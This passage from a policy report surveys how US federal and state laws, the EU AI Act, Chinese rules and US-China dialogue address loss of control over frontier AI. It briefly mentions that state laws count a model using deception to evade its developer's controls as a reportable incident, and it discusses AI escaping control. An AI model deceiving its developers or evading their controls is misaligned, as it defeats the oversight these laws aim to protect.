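Other members of Congress want narrower or more drastic laws. The AI Kill Switch Act, announced by Rep. Lieu's office, would require the largest developers to keep the ability to shut down a system that slips out of control. This would deal with a failure after it starts but would not align the model. A bill from Sanders would permanently ban superintelligence and create a new federal department to enforce the ban (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). An American ban would do part of what MIRI wants, but it would not bind other countries.

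### State laws

The states have gone further than Congress. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires annual independent audits from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require such audits.

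These laws mainly require disclosure. A company must explain how it manages catastrophic risks, but it chooses the method, so a company with a weak framework can comply by following it. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is no more than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the law covers.

The reporting duties could still help with alignment. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state definitions of a critical safety incident include a model using deception to evade its developer's controls, and that one federal draft leaves this out. Requiring companies to report such incidents would make it harder for them to keep near misses quiet, though they can report only the deception they notice.

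The laws also don't cover many developers. California's applies to those that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index, but Epoch estimates that it was trained with about a seventeenth of that many operations. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* explains that developers can keep a training run just below such a limit, and that better algorithms and a little further training can make a model more dangerous without putting it over the limit.

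The White House has opposed even these laws. Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* describes an earlier order that gave the Commerce Department until March 2026 to list "onerous" state laws as possible targets.

### Europe and China

The European Union's AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Its duties for these models began on 2 August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the European Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the duties began.

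The strictest duties apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers must test these models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which includes loss of control among the risks to assess. The Act therefore requires developers to address this risk, but it does not prescribe an alignment method. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw a model.

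Free and open-source models are exempt from some of the paperwork, but not from the duties for systemic risk. Kimi K2.5 falls below the European threshold for those duties, by Epoch AI's estimate, although the Commission can designate models below the threshold because of their abilities. If the Commission ordered an open-weight model withdrawn, websites in Europe could remove the files, but they could not remove copies people already had.

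China's registration and security checks bind Chinese companies more tightly in some ways, because they apply before a service is launched. But the main rules on generative AI, from 2023, cover services for the public inside the country and exempt research and internal use, where an AI might first escape control. The government framework that covers loss of control is voluntary. Beijing could almost certainly halt a Chinese laboratory, but its published rules give little idea of when it would do so for safety reasons.

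### Who is within reach

| Measure | Large US firms | Large Chinese firms | Open-weight releasers | Small or hidden projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June order and framework | Voluntary, with pressure to cooperate | No practical hold | Nothing after release | Not covered |
| Export controls on models | Forced Anthropic to withdraw two | Cannot withdraw a model run in China | Cannot recall copies | Only if officials find them |
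| September accord | Six signed, no legal penalty | None signed | Only those that signed | Not covered |
| State laws | Disclosure and incident reports, with audits in Illinois from 2028 | Hard to enforce without assets in the state | Same duties if large enough | Below the thresholds |
| EU AI Act | Risk reduction, if they sell in Europe | Same, if they sell in Europe | Full duties only for systemic risk | Not covered if they stay off the market |
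| Chinese rules | Only services offered in China | Registration and security checks | Services in China, but not copies run abroad | Research and internal use exempt |

The last column has the fewest entries. Officials cannot send a directive to a project nobody has found, and people who would hide a project are especially unlikely to publish a safety framework.

The record supports only the conclusion that one government could halt a named model within its jurisdiction, which is far from binding every capable developer. If one of the ten developers already used a method that worked, permanently halting one of the other nine would reduce the chance of catastrophe only from 86.7% to 83.4%. The American government halted Anthropic, one of the more careful developers, for less than three weeks.

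### American and Chinese contact on AI risk

To regulate the remaining large developers, the United States and China would need to cooperate, or at least act in parallel. Officials from the two countries held their first intergovernmental talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, without substantive results. Later that year in Lima, their presidents agreed that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. At a 2025 meeting in Busan, South Korea, the presidents called for more cooperation on AI. None of these meetings produced binding rules for AI developers. Talks in July 2026 touched on a grievance over distillation, which Chinese officials defended as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026).

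Unofficial contact has been steadier. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* collects essays by participants from both countries on keeping AI from terrorists and criminals. The two governments' interests largely agree on this subject, since neither wants a terrorist group to attack its power grid or build a biological weapon.

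Kyle Chan, an American participant, suggests common safety guidelines for AI models, so that criminals cannot switch to whichever country's models have the weakest restrictions. The two governments could also share information about people who try to misuse AI. A hotline between them would let officials check before retaliating, since someone might attack one country and make it look as if the attack came from the other.

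Qi Haotian, from the Chinese side, thinks cooperation could begin with small, practical steps, such as both countries adopting similar safeguards against help with chemical and biological weapons. Qi disagrees substantially with anyone who wants a halt, and warns that broad limits on the spread of AI could hold back poorer countries. Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings doubts that the proposals would be enough, because laboratories and computers are easier to hide than nuclear facilities and the great powers would have to act with a shared purpose.

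Zheng Lefeng, another Chinese participant, argues that even a successful agreement between the two countries would not be enough. Like Kapoor and Narayanan, Zheng thinks AI has no equivalent of the scarce materials that made nuclear controls workable. Zheng wants the two powers to agree on a few red lines first, then take them to the United Nations.

Even these modest proposals would work better for some models than others. If both countries required similar safeguards, a criminal would find it harder to get help from a chatbot that runs on a company's own servers, but someone who has already downloaded GLM-5.3 could still remove its safeguards. The essays also concern misuse, which is easier for the two rivals to discuss than loss of control. An agreement on loss of control would have to limit what their own leading companies build, and neither government has offered such limits.
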